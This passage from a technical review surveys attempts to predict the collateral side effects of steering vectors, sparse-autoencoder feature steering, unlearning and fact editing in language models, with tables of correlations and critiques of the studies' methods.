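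The method was worse at predicting the largest side effects. Only about a fifth of the largest 10% of actual effects were among the largest 10% it forecast. A list of the behaviours that change most on average did better. When each was used to pick five behaviours for a new steering vector, 42% to 54% of the list's picks were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the method's. But making the list requires steering the model towards many other behaviours first.

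Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers steered the models and applied the same probes to the actual steered activations, the correlation improved on only one of the three models. Probes fitted to steered activations reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. Probes trained on ordinary text are apparently inaccurate on steered activations, which would be expected if steering pushes activations outside their usual range.

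### Which features have the messiest effects?

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) instead tried to predict which edits would have inconsistent or widespread effects. The study covered 300 sparse-autoencoder features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction to the activation at the last token of many texts and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently the feature shifts the model's output scores in the same direction from one text to the next. Collateral spread is how many features in a later layer change noticeably, relative to the size of the output shift.

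The predictors come from the unsteered model and include how close a feature's direction lies to those of its neighbours, how often it is active alongside other features, and how much its direction would change the scores for the next token if it went straight to the output. A linear model combining such predictors predicted the number of disturbed features with a rank correlation of 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. The most useful predictor of that number was closeness to neighbouring features in GPT-2 and the direct effect on token scores in Pythia and Llama.

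Duan then ranked features that were not in the predictor's training data and used new texts to compare those predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy. Higher stability and lower collateral spread are better.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 and 0.54 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
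| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 and 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 and 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 and 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 and 0.28 |

The forecast was useful in Llama, where the features predicted to be clean had about a quarter less collateral spread, but in Gemma the difference was tiny. Each group had only 25 to 32 features.

Ong and colleagues found a comparable predictor for ordinary steering vectors, the length of Wv. Its rank correlation with the vectors' total side effects was 0.51 to 0.79, which fell to between 0.27 and 0.60 after adjusting for differences in steering strength. Researchers can use such measures to predict that an edit will disturb a lot, but not whether it will harm arithmetic before recall. Nguyen and colleagues' quadratic measure of damage has the same limit, since it also gives one number for the whole edit.

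### Predicting unlearning damage from the texts

Su and colleagues, who found that unlearning damage weakens with distance from the forget set, also tried to predict it before unlearning. They forecast the ratio

ρ = log(rise in perplexity on the tested texts) ÷ log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

where each rise is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before it. If perplexity doubles on the tested texts and quadruples on the forget set, ρ is 0.5. A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that the tested texts suffered as much as the target. The ratio describes how selective the unlearning is, so a user would also need to know how much forgetting to expect before estimating the total damage.

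The predictor uses 80 features of the texts, such as their length, variety of words and similarity to one another. A small separate model turns each passage into a vector. The most informative single feature was the distance between the average vector of the forget set and that of the tested texts, and the damage was greater when this distance was smaller.

The other features are harder to interpret one by one. In the forget set, for example, greater variation in length predicted more damage when length was measured in characters, but less when it was measured in words. Since the two measures are nearly the same, their separate weights mean little. A better check is to remove most features and see how much less accurate the predictions become. Su and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-8B, and the next table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured damage.

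| Unlearning method | Position of the average vectors only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Similarity between the two sets of texts therefore carries much of the information, though not all of it.

The researchers trained the predictor on eight topics and tested it on a ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had been the test topic. They kept a tenth topic separate. The figures below are the share of variation in ρ that the best of three statistical models explained.

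| Model and method | Nine topics in turn | Tenth topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 82% | 71% |
| Llama, NPO | 82% | 58% |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 87% | 75% |
| Qwen, NPO | 53% | 69% |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 83% | 89% |

Picking the best of three after seeing the results makes the predictor look more accurate than it would be in use. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three explained from 26% to 75% of the variation on the tenth topic. The rank correlations are also inconsistent. For UNDIAL, Su and colleagues report 0.86 to 0.90 across the two models in one part of the paper but 0.59 on Llama in the table above, though they say both use the same test.

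These tests show that the predictor can handle new topics. They don't show whether it can handle new unlearning methods, because the researchers trained a separate predictor for each combination of model and method and never applied one method's predictor to another method. They also did not test RMU, and they caution that methods that act on a model's representations may cause a different pattern of damage.

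Other studies also link the damage to similarity. In *GONE* (2026), the probability of the right answer after unlearning differed by 10% between the retained facts most and least similar to the forgotten ones. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same trend and used it to protect the model by training more often on the retained texts closest to the forget set.

Sometimes no method can avoid the damage. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition that shows, before a step of unlearning, whether any small change to the weights could achieve the required forgetting without harming performance on the retain set, the data the model should still handle well. For example, no such change would exist if the forget set and the retain set were identical.

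Whether editing one fact changes another may depend on how similarly the model stores them, not on how related their meanings are, so an edit could affect a logically unrelated fact. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compared the gradients of pairs of facts, meaning the weight changes that training on each fact would cause. The similarity of the gradients correlated at up to 0.85 with how far an edit to one fact carried over to the other. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) also found more unwanted changes where the facts to be preserved were packed closely together, but it treats this as a correlation, not a proven cause.

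### Fragile abilities or unlucky pairings?

In both the steering and unlearning results, collateral damage has a structure that exists before the edit, but the results conflict on what matters most. Ong and colleagues found that the affected behaviour mattered most and that similarity was a weak guide. In Su and colleagues' results, comparing the tested texts with the forget set was more informative than anything about the tested texts alone.

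Some of this conflict probably comes from what each group tested. All the unlearning tests measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages, so the topics may have differed little in how fragile they were. The 67 behaviours were much more varied. The edits also work differently. Steering adds the same vector whatever the text is about, whereas unlearning changes the weights in response to particular texts, and Dolgova and Stich showed in simpler models why this damages performance most on similar inputs. One group also compared steering vectors while the other compared texts, so even if similarity between vectors predicts damage poorly, similarity between texts may still predict it.

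Benchmark scores provide some evidence that arithmetic word problems are sensitive to many kinds of steering. For each steering vector, Raj chose the most effective strength that kept losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag within 3 percentage points, with a margin for sampling error. At those strengths, GSM8K scores still fell by an average of 10 points across seven behaviours and four models. With only 64 questions, the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. GSM8K was also the only one of the four tests that required a written solution, and the only one not used to choose the strength.

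The breakdown that Ong and colleagues used for steering can also be applied to benchmark results described earlier. The unlearning row below uses the losses on TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K under Jeung and colleagues' nine methods. The fact-editing row uses the losses on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K in the five runs tabulated from Li, Liu and colleagues' experiments. Both sets of losses are corrected for chance.

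| Experiment | Explained by the ability or behaviour affected | Explained by the edit | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, judged behaviours | 34–49% | 5–15% | 46–51% |
| Unlearning one document | 51% | 22% | 28% |
| Editing facts | 2% | 79% | 19% |

In the unlearning experiment, the damage depended most on which ability was tested, with GSM8K scores usually falling much further than scores on the other two tests. But all nine methods had the same target, so the experiment couldn't show whether a different target would change the order. In the fact-editing runs, the three abilities lost similar amounts on average, although the gap between two of them reached 66 points in one run. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, but they show no sign of a fixed order.

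A good forecast would therefore need to account for both how sensitive an ability is in general and how closely it is related to the target. Research on ordinary fine-tuning suggests one way to combine them. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) recorded which examples a model forgot after learning each of many tasks. A few simple patterns accounted for most of the forgetting, so they could predict what a new task would make the model forget without testing it on every example. Researchers might be able to do the same for edits by measuring a few abilities after each edit and estimating the rest, but these studies have not tried this on recall, commonsense, arithmetic and long reasoning together.
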